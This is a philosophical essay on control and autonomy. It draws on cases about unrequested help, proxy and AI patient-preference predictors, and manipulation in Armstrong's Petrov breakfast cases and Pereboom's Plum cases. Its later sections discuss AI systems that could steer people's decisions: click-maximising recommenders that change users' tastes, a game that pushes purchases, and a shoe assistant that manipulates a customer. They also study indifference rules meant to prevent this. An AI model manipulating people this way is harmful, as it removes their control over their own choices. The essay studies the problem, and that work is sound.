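English judges have been much less willing to make people pay for help they didn't request. In *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co* (1886), the owner of a mortgaged insurance policy had paid premiums on it and wanted to be repaid before the lender. The Court of Appeal refused. Lord Justice Bowen stated a general principle that spending money to preserve someone else's property does not by itself oblige that person to repay it: "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs."

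In *The Place of Negotiorum Gestio in English Law*, Marasinghe lists several reasons lawyers have given for this attitude. English law relied so heavily on contract that judges found it hard to see what else could make the owner liable. In the eighteenth century they briefly treated moral obligations as legally binding, then rejected the idea. Some also feared that the doctrine would be too vague to limit. Judges also worried that people who rescued property might hold it to ransom. In a 1793 case, a man had saved someone else's timber from a river and refused to return it until he was paid. Lord Eyre thought it better to leave such rewards to the owner's gratitude.

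One exception is agency of necessity, in which an emergency can entitle someone to act for an owner who has given no instructions. The traditional example is a ship's captain who has to spend money to save the cargo. In 1874 a court applied similar reasoning to a horse that had arrived by train with nobody there to collect it. The railway company had put the horse in a stable, and the court made the owner pay for the stabling after he refused.

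Marasinghe argues that English courts had accepted the Roman doctrine all along under other names, and that Bowen's remark wasn't needed to decide the case before him. In one of his examples, from 1788, a woman had died in England while her husband was in Jamaica, and her father paid for the funeral. The husband had not requested or agreed to this, but the court made him repay the father.

These cases show that English judges sometimes made people pay for what others did without their knowledge. But most of them differ from the neighbour's case. The husband already had a legal duty to bury his wife, which her father performed for him. The railway company already had the horse and could not reasonably leave it on the platform. The neighbour has no duty to look after the house, and the homeowner has no duty to repair it, so on Bowen's principle she would not have to pay him.

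American courts can be more generous. In *Berry v. Barbour* (1954), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma considered repairs to a theatre in Norman. The building caught fire on 17 April 1949 while contractors were installing a steel beam, and firemen had to cut holes in the roof. The owner, Charles Berry, was in Germany until the end of August and had left nobody in charge. The contractors repaired the roof at once to keep out the weather, and later asked him for $937.25.

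Berry said the contractors had caused the fire, but the trial court found they had not been negligent. He also argued that he had never agreed to the repair. The Supreme Court held that he had to pay anyway, because in such an emergency the law imposes an obligation on the owner "without regard to his assent". Lawyers call this a quasi-contract, although it isn't an agreement. The court quoted a legal encyclopedia's statement that courts often impose such obligations against people's intentions.

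Berry had admitted in court that he ought to pay if the repair was necessary and the contractors hadn't caused the fire, so the civil-law test would probably have given the same result, though for different reasons. If he had been planning to demolish the theatre, that would have counted in his favour under the civil-law test, while the Oklahoma court's reasoning, taken literally, gives little weight to what he wanted. The contractors were also already working for him, which makes them more like the railway company than a neighbour.

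On both sides of the Atlantic, an owner may have to pay for something she knew nothing about, but nobody infers from this that she controlled it. The court's later decision against Berry did not increase the influence he had over his roof in May 1949.

### The secret helper

In the fourth case, unlike the one where she gets a bill, the homeowner never finds out what has happened. The neighbour knows her so well that he chooses the roofer, tiles and week she would have chosen. He has the work done because she would have wanted it, and would have left the roof alone if she hadn't. He pays for everything himself and never tells her, and by August the roof looks just as it did when she left.

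This repair meets Pettit's first two conditions for indirect control. She may still have lost something, even though she has €1,000 more than if she had paid for the repair herself.

When the neighbour rang the roofer without telling the owner, she lost the chance to object. She wouldn't have used it, but an unused chance can still be worth having. Sen's shopper, for example, loses something when every product disappears except the one she was going to buy. The chance to object also protects against mistakes. We know from the story that the neighbour guessed correctly, but he couldn't be sure of that when he rang the roofer. If he could have telephoned her first, he took a risk with her house that he could easily have avoided.

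The loss grows if he carries on. Suppose he secretly looks after the house every summer for ten years. Each year there is a one-in-twenty chance that she comes to want something different from what he is doing, and he never notices the change. The chance that he is still doing what she wants after ten years is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A caretaker might also fail to keep up with changes in her wishes, but she could easily correct him. She can't revise an arrangement she doesn't know exists, so she lacks what Pettit calls virtual control. She might notice some of the neighbour's mistakes, but she would probably attribute them to the weather.

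She also fails to learn things she needs to know for other decisions. Because she believes her roof came through a bad storm undamaged, she may decide against better insurance, or tell a buyer in good faith that the roof has never needed work. She makes these decisions without interference, but they are worse because of what the neighbour is hiding, so his help has reduced her control over decisions he had no part in.

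Deciding about the roof might also have taught her something about what she wants. She might have paid the €1,000 bill and then realised that she was tired of owning an old house. The neighbour could be right that she would have ordered the repair in June and still not foresee that ordering it would have led her to sell the house in July. A defender of the fourth view could say that she decided about the roof through him because he completed her reasoning about it, but nobody had the further thoughts that the bill would have prompted.

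Not knowing is less of a loss when the person has chosen it. A busy woman may tell her caretaker to handle repairs without telling her the details, and the Restatement allows principals to decline information in much this way. She knows that somebody is looking after the house, and she can ask him about it whenever she likes. A surprise party stays secret for only a few hours, and a guest of honour who hates it can make sure that nobody gives her another. The homeowner has neither protection against her neighbour, even though his motives are friendlier, because she can't question him or prevent a repeat until she finds out that he called a roofer.

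## Whether others can tell what a person would have chosen

The neighbour who secretly had the roof repaired knew which tiles the homeowner would have picked. Few helpers know anyone that well, and even a loyal helper can't give a person indirect control without being able to tell what that person would have chosen. Some of the best evidence of how well people can tell this comes from medicine, because doctors often need a decision about a patient who can't speak.

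### Deciding as the patient would have decided

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, called S, whose heart stopped, leaving her brain without oxygen. Six months later she is in a vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

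People who make a substituted judgment decide for someone by asking what that person would have chosen. Those who decide by best interests ask which treatment would be best for the patient. On one common account, that is the treatment a reasonable person would want in the patient's condition. The two approaches can lead to different decisions. For example, a blood transfusion might save a Jehovah's Witness who is bleeding heavily, but he would probably refuse it.

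If doctors go by what reasonable people want, they will treat S like anyone else in her condition. Her own preference affects what happens only if someone works out what it was and the doctors follow it. Substituted judgment, done well, therefore meets Pettit's first two conditions for indirect control.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) sets out the usual order of priority for deciding on a patient's behalf. Relatives and doctors should first follow wishes that the patient expressed while able to decide, ideally in an advance directive. Without those, they should work out what she would have wanted from her values and past choices. They should decide by her best interests only if they know too little about her to do that. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that a directive is more than good evidence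 of a preference, because the patient has made a choice by writing it.

The law sometimes combines the two standards. *Substituted Decision Making and the Dispositional Choice Account* explains that Britain's Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to decide in the patient's best interests, but also to consider her past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her.

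*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Researchers have measured how well people answer the factual question.

### How often relatives are right

Researchers ask people who can still communicate what they would want if they couldn't, because an unconscious patient can't confirm whether a relative has guessed correctly. In one study, participants imagine that a stroke has left them in a coma and on a ventilator, and that after a few months the doctor thinks they are unlikely to wake. They say whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and a proxy, usually a relative, separately predicts their answer.

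In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies that tested how well proxies predict patients' treatment choices. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. More than nine in ten scenarios involved treatment to save or prolong the patient's life. Proxies predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Proxies whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than the proxies.

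*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median of 71 per cent agreement, but two of its studies suggest that some kinds of conversation may help. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, proxies who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate than those who hadn't. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, proxies did better if they had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Both studies were small, so they don't overturn the larger review.

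People also overestimate how well they know each other. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same survey. On three questions about medical treatment, they got an average of 1.9 of their partner's answers right. They also rated how important their partner considered eleven other things, such as not being a burden, on a four-point scale. On average, they matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of these and knew whether their partner considered the thing important on 8.6. Depending on the question, between 35 and 81 per cent of people were right. More than 80 per cent had said they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, and they were more accurate than the rest.

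All these figures are for imaginary illnesses. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that relatives do worse when the illness is real, because they are under stress and have to take in complicated medical facts. This would be hard to test. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that patients who die can't say whether the relative was right, and patients who recover may no longer want what they wanted before they fell ill.

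### Predicting from other patients or from the patient's own words

If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, statistics might do better. Shalowitz and colleagues imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. A doctor would enter these facts into a computer, which would show what share of similar people want antibiotics in that situation.

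They didn't yet have the data for this, so they tested a much simpler rule based on American surveys. It assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of a life in which they can reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't want it. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with the proxies, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the proxies 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the proxies did better than 68 per cent.

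In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a "patient preference predictor". It would rely on a large survey that asked people about their treatment preferences and facts such as their age, sex and religion.

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024. Developers would take a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and train it further on material by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Earp and colleagues call the result a "digital psychological twin" that doctors could consult. If most young women in S's condition would refuse the feeding tube, but S's own writing suggested that she would want it, the twin should predict that she would want it. Ideally, it would also estimate how sure S was and how she wanted others to make the decision.

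*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first test of a predictor that used machine learning. The test used data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that doctors would probably have in their records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised predictor.

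None of those models was a language model trained on a patient's writing. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* comes a little closer, because it tested the language model GPT-4. The researchers used real cancer patients' answers to create 50 artificial patients, each of whom made 48 choices between two treatments, and asked GPT-4 to predict some of those choices. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* reports that GPT-4 is about 70 per cent accurate in work of this kind, but only for patients with similar preferences.

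Researchers in Singapore are building a predictor that learns from a person's answers to made-up medical scenarios. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between an early prototype and the participants, but doesn't say how many people took part.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals had not adopted any of these predictors by late 2025, eighteen years after they were first proposed. The paper attributes this to the predictors' design. Most give a few general answers, as an advance directive does, but a doctor treating a severe brain injury has to make a series of decisions as the patient's condition changes.

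### Why accuracy is not control

Suppose 100 unconscious patients could all have the same operation. If they could speak, 80 would refuse it and 20 would accept. One hospital never operates. Another asks each patient's relative, who has a 70 per cent chance of being right, whether the patient would accept or refuse.

| Who decides | Right about the 80 who would refuse | Right about the 20 who would accept | Right overall |
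|---|---|---|---|
| A rule of never operating | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| A relative | 56 | 14 | 70 |

The rule is more accurate, but nobody's preference affects its outcome. A patient who would accept the operation has no chance of getting it, and the 80 who would refuse get their way only because their preference happens to match the rule.

With a relative deciding, a patient who would accept the operation has a 70 per cent chance of getting it, and one who would refuse has a 30 per cent chance. The patient's preference therefore changes the chance of an operation by 40 percentage points. In general, if the relative is right with probability *a* in both groups, the preference changes the chance by

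*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1.

If a share *s* of patients want the more popular option, a rule that always chooses that option is right with probability *s*. So the rule is more accurate whenever *s* is greater than *a*, but it never gives anyone any influence.

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department who had come in for something other than a stroke. They asked what each patient would choose after a stroke, then asked the same questions of a relative or friend the patient had named as proxy. Two questions were about ordinary treatment, and two were about joining a trial of an experimental treatment. One of these trials was adaptive, meaning that new patients would be more likely to get whichever treatment was doing better so far.

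| What the patient could choose | Proxies who were right | Always giving the more popular answer | Proxy said yes when the patient did | Proxy said yes when the patient said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 191 of 195 | 4 of 5 |
| A procedure to remove the clot instead of the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 | 9 of 181 |
| A standard trial instead of the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 | 18 of 157 |
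| An adaptive trial instead of the drug | 49% | 58% | 57 of 116 | 43 of 84 |

In all four cases, someone who knew only which answer was more popular and always gave it would have been right more often than the proxies were.

Proxies matched patients' choices about the clot-removal procedure 87 per cent of the time, but they chose it for only two of the 19 patients who wanted it. That is 11 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of the patients who didn't want it, so patients' wishes made very little difference to what proxies chose. For the adaptive trial, proxies said yes slightly less often for patients who wanted to join than for those who didn't. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that relatives predict no better than chance, which is too harsh a summary of the 16 earlier studies but fair for this question.

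Bryant and colleagues conclude that proxies predict well for standard treatments. They point out that statistics that correct for chance agreement can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Most of these patients would indeed have got the treatment they wanted, but mainly because most of them wanted the same one, and 19 patients are too few to measure the proxies' influence precisely.

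Shalowitz and colleagues' rule gives everyone in the same medical situation the same answer, whatever each person prefers. The proxies were only as accurate as the rule, but at least their answers could vary from one patient to another.

The Swiss predictor's 70.6 per cent accuracy seems only modestly better than always predicting that a person would want resuscitation. In Meier and colleagues' smaller sample from the same survey, that prediction would have been right for the 63.3 per cent who wanted it.

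Even if a relative is right 70 per cent of the time in both groups, this does not show that the relative's answers depend on what the patient wants. Relatives often assume that the patient wants what they want themselves. Suppose a devout wife asks for every possible treatment for her husband because of her own faith. If devout people tend to marry each other, she and others like her will often be right. But she would have made the same request if her husband had lost his faith without telling her.

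### Does a prediction need the patient's reasons?

Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin object that accurate statistics aren't enough to respect a patient's autonomy. On a strong version of the objection, people who decide for a patient should use only reasons and evidence that the patient would have taken into account. For example, if a man would refuse dialysis because he hates being attached to machines, being 70 and having a degree are not his reasons, even if they help predict his choice.

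Earp and colleagues reply that nobody expects this much of relatives. If a daughter remembers her father saying last month that he wouldn't want dialysis, doctors can act on it even if she doesn't know why he said it. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either.

This answers the demand that the predictor understand the patient's reasons. But the daughter's memory still has an advantage over the statistics. If her father had wanted dialysis, he would have told her, and she would have given the doctors a different answer. His age and education would have been the same, so a prediction based on them would not have changed. The same problem arises for the predictor who asked Ann only what she had for breakfast.

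A personalised predictor could share the daughter's advantage if its answer depends on what the patient wrote. Starke and Jox worry that it won't, because a model trained on one person's writing may fall back on the views most common in the text it learned from first. It would then fail patients who want something unusual, who are the ones who most need it. Earp and colleagues think developers can solve this by adjusting how strongly the personal material affects the model. Researchers could check this by reporting accuracy separately for patients with rare preferences, as the Michigan figures allow.

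*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, notes that any prediction of what a person would choose seems futile to those who think people must decide for themselves. It adds that guesses by relatives should then seem just as futile.

For similar reasons, Funer and Hempeler want developers to put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into building predictors. In one proposal that combines the two, a predictor would draft a directive while the patient was still well. She would correct the draft and, by signing it, make a decision of her own.

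### Earlier and later selves

A directive or a prediction can reflect what someone used to want but no longer does. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. Earp and colleagues answer that a personalised predictor could use material from the patient's last few weeks, whereas a directive may be many years old. But recent material is less helpful if the illness itself changes what the patient wants.

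The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed such a case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo has Alzheimer's disease and seems very happy. Dworkin supposes that years earlier, when she was well, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she ever developed Alzheimer's. He then supposes that she gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin thinks doctors should follow the document because Margo signed it when she could still judge what would make her life go well as a whole. He distinguishes these critical interests, such as close relationships and integrity, from experiential interests, such as the enjoyment of listening to music. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but he believes that how it ends still matters to how well it has gone, much as the last scene matters to a play.

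The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people don't think of their lives as stories that need the right ending. People who sign such documents may also know little about what living with dementia is like, and by the time they find out, they can no longer change their minds. Dresser would give more weight to the patient as she is now, who enjoys her life and would lose it if the document were followed.

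Substituted judgment doesn't settle the dispute. When doctors ask what Sen's unconscious patient would say if he woke up, they imagine the same man awake, but to ask what Margo would choose if she were competent, they have to imagine her without the condition that changed what she cares about. Pettit wouldn't let doctors go by what a patient would choose if he were braver, and it isn't obvious that they may go by what Margo would choose if she were well.

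If the doctors follow the document, the woman who signed it controls what happens to Margo. Margo is then like the widow who can't take back the power she gave her nephew, except that the widow knew what she was trying to take back. Many people would want such control over their own old age, but that doesn't show that it should outweigh the wishes of the person they become.

### When patients want their relatives to decide

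Some patients may care less about which treatment they get than about who chooses it. Suppose a man wants his wife to decide whatever she thinks best, because she will have to live with the result. If she chooses a treatment he would have refused, a study of how accurately she predicts his choices would count this as an error, but she has done what he wanted. He has given up control over the treatment in order to control who decides, like the investor who appoints an agent for her judgment.

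Mainz similarly objects to predictors because people may have strong preferences about how others work out what they want. A patient might not want a computer to infer her wishes from her age and sex, or from her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor in advance, or choose what material it may use.

It isn't clear how many people would rather leave the decision to their family. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. So most people may want relatives to decide partly because they expect their relatives to guess their wishes correctly.

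*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one liked the idea of a tool that predicts patients' preferences, and the other five wouldn't use one because they had decided by the patient's best interests. A major theme was that relatives should determine how the decision is made, rather than the patient's preferences. That suits a patient who wants his wife to decide. But a patient who wanted her own preferences followed would lose indirect control to a relative who thinks this way, even if the relative knew her well.

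Doctors could avoid many of these conflicts by asking people, while they are well, whether relatives should use their own judgment or say what the person would have chosen. But many people never write a directive, and they may not answer this question either, in which case someone will have to guess which they would have preferred.

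## When a prediction is used to steer the person

A doctor who can predict what a patient would choose can use that knowledge to follow her wishes or to get around them. Suppose he wants her to have an operation and knows that she does whatever her sister recommends. He can ask the sister to recommend it before he speaks to the patient. Steering her decision in this way seems to threaten her control over it, but merely predicting it doesn't.

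### What Petrov had for breakfast

On 26 September 1983, early-warning satellites reported that five nuclear missiles were heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who saw the report, had orders to pass such warnings to his superiors, but he disobeyed. Soviet policy was to launch on warning, so obeying could easily have started a nuclear war.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, compares several versions of this decision. He made up the breakfast.

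- We know what Petrov decided.
- We also know that he had porridge that morning, and that he would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs.
- Somebody gave him the porridge in order to bring about his decision.
- A gunman held him hostage and forced him not to report the warning.

In the first version, only what other people know changes. If Petrov was free while he was making up his mind, that doesn't change when we hear what he decided.

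In the second version, we learn something that was already true of Petrov. Whether it is worrying depends on how the porridge affected him. If a good breakfast kept him calm enough to ask why anyone would start a war with only five missiles, he was still responding to reasons. If it made him too sleepy to care, he had less control than we thought, but the discovery didn't reduce it.

The third version is harder. Petrov eats the same porridge and has the same thoughts as before, and Armstrong asks why the purpose of the breakfast should matter, since somebody had to choose it. One answer is that the purpose changes what would have happened if Petrov had been a different sort of man. For example, some officers might report warnings only after eating eggs, and others only after eating porridge.

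| | An officer who reports only after eggs | An officer who reports only after porridge |
|---|---|---|
| A cook who serves porridge every Monday | Porridge, no report | Porridge, report |
| A cook who wants no report | Porridge, no report | Eggs, no report |

What happens still depends on what the officer is like with the first cook, but not with the second, because the second cook adjusts the breakfast to the officer.

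The gunman doesn't need to know how breakfast affects Petrov's decision. Armstrong thinks that Petrov is still as free as ever in one philosophical sense, because he can choose to report the warning and die. But something outside Petrov's head has clearly gone wrong. Armstrong calls the threat coercion, which narrows people's options, and he calls it manipulation when someone chooses Petrov's breakfast to steer him. A coerced man at least knows that somebody is trying to control him. If Petrov had already decided not to report the warning and ignored the gun, he would be like Frankfurt's Jones, who did what he had decided to do regardless of a threat.

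One reader of Armstrong's essay remarked that in the last two versions the main character seems to be the cook or the kidnapper, not Petrov. Another doubted that knowledge is harmless. Suppose a man gives a child something that looks like a water pistol but fires a dangerous chemical, and he can predict whom the child will shoot. The man is more to blame the more he foresees, but his foresight doesn't reduce the child's control, because the child doesn't know what is in the pistol whether or not the man foresees anything.

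### Knowing the effect without aiming at it

Armstrong is mainly concerned with AI systems that may become very good at predicting people. He thinks it would be foolish to keep them ignorant. They also can't avoid influencing people. A butler has to give Petrov something for breakfast or let him go hungry, and hunger would affect his decision too. So Armstrong proposes a kind of indifference. The butler may know how each breakfast would affect Petrov's decision, but must not take that effect into account when choosing what to serve. Armstrong admits the idea still needs an exact definition.

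Suppose the butler scores breakfasts for taste and nutrition, giving eggs 7 and porridge 6. He also knows that Petrov will report the warning if served eggs but not if served porridge, and he would give 100 points to preventing the report. If he steers Petrov, he adds those points to porridge's score and serves it, since 106 beats 7. If he is indifferent to the report, he leaves the 100 points out and serves eggs.

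The rule therefore lets the butler change Petrov's decision, as long as he doesn't choose the eggs for that purpose. One reader objected that everything an AI system does will influence people somehow, so somebody has to say which influences count as manipulation. Armstrong's rule partly answers this objection because it depends on the butler's reasons, not on the effects of his actions, but in this example following it also leads to a war.

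Another reader suggested that the butler could account for his influence by telling Petrov about it. Petrov could then make allowance for the porridge, or ask for eggs. The prediction would no longer be hidden, and people can usually accept or reject a prediction they have been told. The reader conceded that an AI system much cleverer than Petrov might not be able to explain everything it knew. And if Petrov were as contrary as the teenager who defies his father's predictions, the butler could use the explanation itself to steer him.

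A third objection was that people often welcome steering, as when they pay teachers, therapists and fitness instructors to change how they behave. The same reader thought that even taking Petrov hostage would be right if nothing else could save so many lives. Armstrong agreed that saving the world is a clear exception, but said that he and some other people still value not being manipulated.

Both seem right. A man who hires a fitness instructor has authorised her to push him, and can dismiss her. Petrov hasn't authorised the cook or the gunman. If one of them prevents a war, that may justify taking away some of Petrov's control, but he has still lost that control.

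Another reader imagined that Petrov wants as many people as possible to die, and that a clairvoyant sits down with him for an open-ended conversation. They agree that she may appeal to his feelings about imaginary cases but may not shame him with insults. She foresees that she will persuade him, and she does so within the rules. Although she is trying to bring about a particular decision, Petrov knows this and has agreed to it, and he can weigh everything she says, so he seems to keep much more control than he has with the cook.

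### When indifference isn't enough

Ryan Carey and colleagues proposed a rule like Armstrong's for a website that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. The website should predict what users would click on if its posts had not changed their opinions. Armstrong and Gorman examined the proposal in *Counterfactual control incentives*, and a reader of their essay gave an example in which it works.

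The website suggests five posts in turn, and users leave as soon as they decline one. They click on each cat post with a probability of 50 per cent. They are only 40 per cent likely to click on a first panda post, but it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on all the others. The expected number of clicks is

cats: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

pandas: 0.4 × 5 = 2.

A website designed only to get clicks therefore shows pandas. Under Carey's rule, it chooses what to show as if users' interest in pandas would stay at 40 per cent, so it shows cats and does not change their taste.

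Armstrong and Gorman describe a case in which the rule can fail. A mobile game sells an expensive mace that is no better than a cheaper sword. A program chooses opponents for new players, with the goal of getting the players to spend money. A player who loses to somebody with a mace comes to overrate maces, but also learns something about how to fight with one. The program is supposed to predict what the player would buy if the loss had only taught them about fighting with a mace. But in its records the two effects always occur together, so the records fit two theories equally well: that people buy maces because they overrate them, and that people buy maces because they know how to use them. If the program adopts the second theory, it will keep choosing opponents with maces, just as it would have done without the rule.

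Carey and colleagues accepted that a system with no incentive to change people's opinions may still change them as a side effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) adds that removing the incentive makes people's beliefs safe only if the beliefs are stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm them. An indifferent butler is safe for most people because their breakfast seldom affects an important decision, but it is not safe for Armstrong's Petrov, whose breakfast could.

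### The same shoes whatever you preferred

One reader of Armstrong's first essay proposed a test based on the person's choice instead of the influencer's aims. Suppose you ask an AI system to help you choose shoes. If you end up with blue shoes whatever you preferred at the start, the system is probably manipulating you. A non-manipulative helper tells you more about the shoes and lets your choice depend on your preferences. This is a test for failures of what Pettit calls content-independence.

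Another reader replied with the example of a shop assistant who says, "We only have blue shoes in stock." If this is true, a woman who needs shoes for a wedding that afternoon will buy blue ones whatever color she would have preferred, but nobody has manipulated her. Similarly, an honest geometry teacher brings pupils to the same conclusion whatever they believed at the start.

We can ask what would have happened if the customer had preferred something else, but it also helps to ask what would have happened if the assistant had wanted something else.

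| What the assistant does | Does the sale depend on what she prefers? | Does it depend on what he wants to sell? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows her every pair and answers her questions | Yes | No |
| Talks her into the pair he wants to sell | No | Yes |
| Tells her truthfully that there are only blue shoes | No | No |

The honest assistant would have had to say that there were only blue shoes even if he had wanted to sell brown ones. But an assistant who says the same thing while hiding brown shoes in the back room, so that he can get rid of the blue ones, is manipulating the customer. The geometry teacher also passes this second test, because he would have to teach the same theorem even if he wished it were false.

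One critic of the original test pointed out that a skilled manipulator may also stop you from noticing what you would otherwise have chosen. Its proposer reasonably answered that the test was the best way they had found to think about manipulation and was not meant as a watertight definition. The criticism shows that victims may find the test hard to apply, which is also true of most tests for lying.

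A more serious problem is that steering can follow a person's preference. Suppose the assistant has served the same woman for years and knows which pair she would choose if she compared them carefully. He also knows that when she is tired she buys whichever pair she tries on last. She is tired today, so he makes sure the last pair is the brown pair she would have chosen. If she had preferred blue, he would have made sure the blue pair came last. The owner values her business and would dismiss him for doing anything else.

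She passes the shoe test and meets all three of Pettit's conditions for indirect control, but the assistant is still steering her. Another reader noticed the same gap in a related proposal, which requires an AI system only to protect people's ability to get what they want. Such a system may manipulate people into having that ability, and some people object to being manipulated even for their own good.

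Her decision no longer responds to the shoes. If the brown pair has a loose heel that the assistant hasn't noticed, she will buy it anyway, whereas she might have found the loose heel if she had compared the pairs. She has indirect control over which shoes she takes home, but little of what Fischer calls guidance control, because her own thinking contributed so little to the choice.

### From manipulation to determinism

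Some philosophers use extreme cases of steering to argue that nobody is free if determinism is true. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the argument in three steps:

1. The victim of manipulation is neither free nor responsible.
2. No difference between the victim and an ordinary person in a deterministic universe is relevant to freedom or responsibility.
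3. So if determinism is true, ordinary people are neither free nor responsible.

Derk Pereboom supports the second step with four cases in which Professor Plum kills a woman called White:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about what to do. This makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and the selfish reasoning leads him to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly and kill her.
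3. He grew up in a selfish society that gave him the same habits of thought.
4. He has the same habits in an ordinary deterministic universe where nobody has manipulated him.

In all four cases, Plum responds to reasons and approves of his own desires, which many compatibilists think is enough for freedom. Pereboom argues that no case differs from the next in any way that matters. He thinks the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in the first case is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision, and the same is true in the fourth.

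In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a single manipulator acts only once. A goddess called Diana wants an event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and the state of everything in it, so she can work out what kind of fertilised egg will bring the event about, and she creates it. The egg grows into Ernie, a sane and self-controlled man. Thirty years later, he thinks about what to do and does what Diana planned. Bernie does the same thing for the same reasons, but nobody designed him. If Ernie isn't free, it is hard to explain why Bernie would be.

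One way to resist these arguments is to accept that the victims are responsible, as Frankfurt did. He thought it irrelevant whether a person's character came from natural forces or from somebody's deliberate design.

In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) defends him by arguing that a person's first free action must come from a character they didn't choose, because they have not yet done anything freely that could have shaped it. Cyr compares this with Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", in which a brain-damaged man called Mark receives an implant modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men. He starts with all their tastes and has to decide which to keep. Mark concludes that other people also inherit their tastes, from millions of ancestors.

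Beth's case, which Cyr takes from Mele, troubles people most. Beth has worked for years to become a kind person. One night psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who has trained himself to enjoy cruelty. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, and kills him. Cyr says Beth is less free than most adults but still free.

Beth does differ from a child, who has no earlier character for anyone to erase. The psychologists have done the old Beth a terrible wrong, and she had no control over what she became. But that doesn't show that the new Beth has no control over whether she kills George. Fischer similarly suggests that in such cases people mistake the victim's loss of autonomy for a loss of responsibility.

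Michael McKenna takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. Someone with an open mind about determinism should start with the fourth case and be unsure whether Plum is responsible. If the neighbouring cases really don't differ, that person should be unsure about the first case too. The lack of a difference can't by itself show whether to carry a judgment from the first case to the fourth or from the fourth to the first.

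### Does a manipulator make a difference?

Other philosophers accept that the victims aren't responsible but deny that ordinary people are like them. One suggested difference is that the psychologists bypassed the victim's ability to examine her own values. This fits Beth but not Ernie, who grew up and examined his values like anyone else.

Gideon Yaffe focuses on the manipulator instead. He imagines a ruler who raises a prisoner in a dark room to make him docile, and another person who is in the same conditions through bad luck. If the prisoner began to have rebellious thoughts, the ruler would correct him, while nobody would interfere with the other person. Yaffe says "fewer lives are available" to the prisoner.

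De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, answer that Frankfurt's Black also leaves Jones with fewer lives he could lead, though Jones seems fully responsible because Black never interferes. Perhaps manipulation affects responsibility only if the manipulator interferes and gets the result he intended. But suppose the psychologists want a kind woman to kill George and mistakenly cause her to kill Henry instead. She seems no more responsible for killing Henry than she would have been for killing George. De Marco and Cyr also discuss a woman whose values change in the same way because of an electromagnetic storm over her house.

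These are good objections to the claim that a victim's responsibility depends on what the manipulator intended, but they matter less to the question of who has control. The psychologists control whom the woman kills when they succeed, but nobody else controls it when they make a mistake or when there is only a storm. A person can lose control without anyone else gaining it, as Petrov did when he sleepily ate his Monday porridge.

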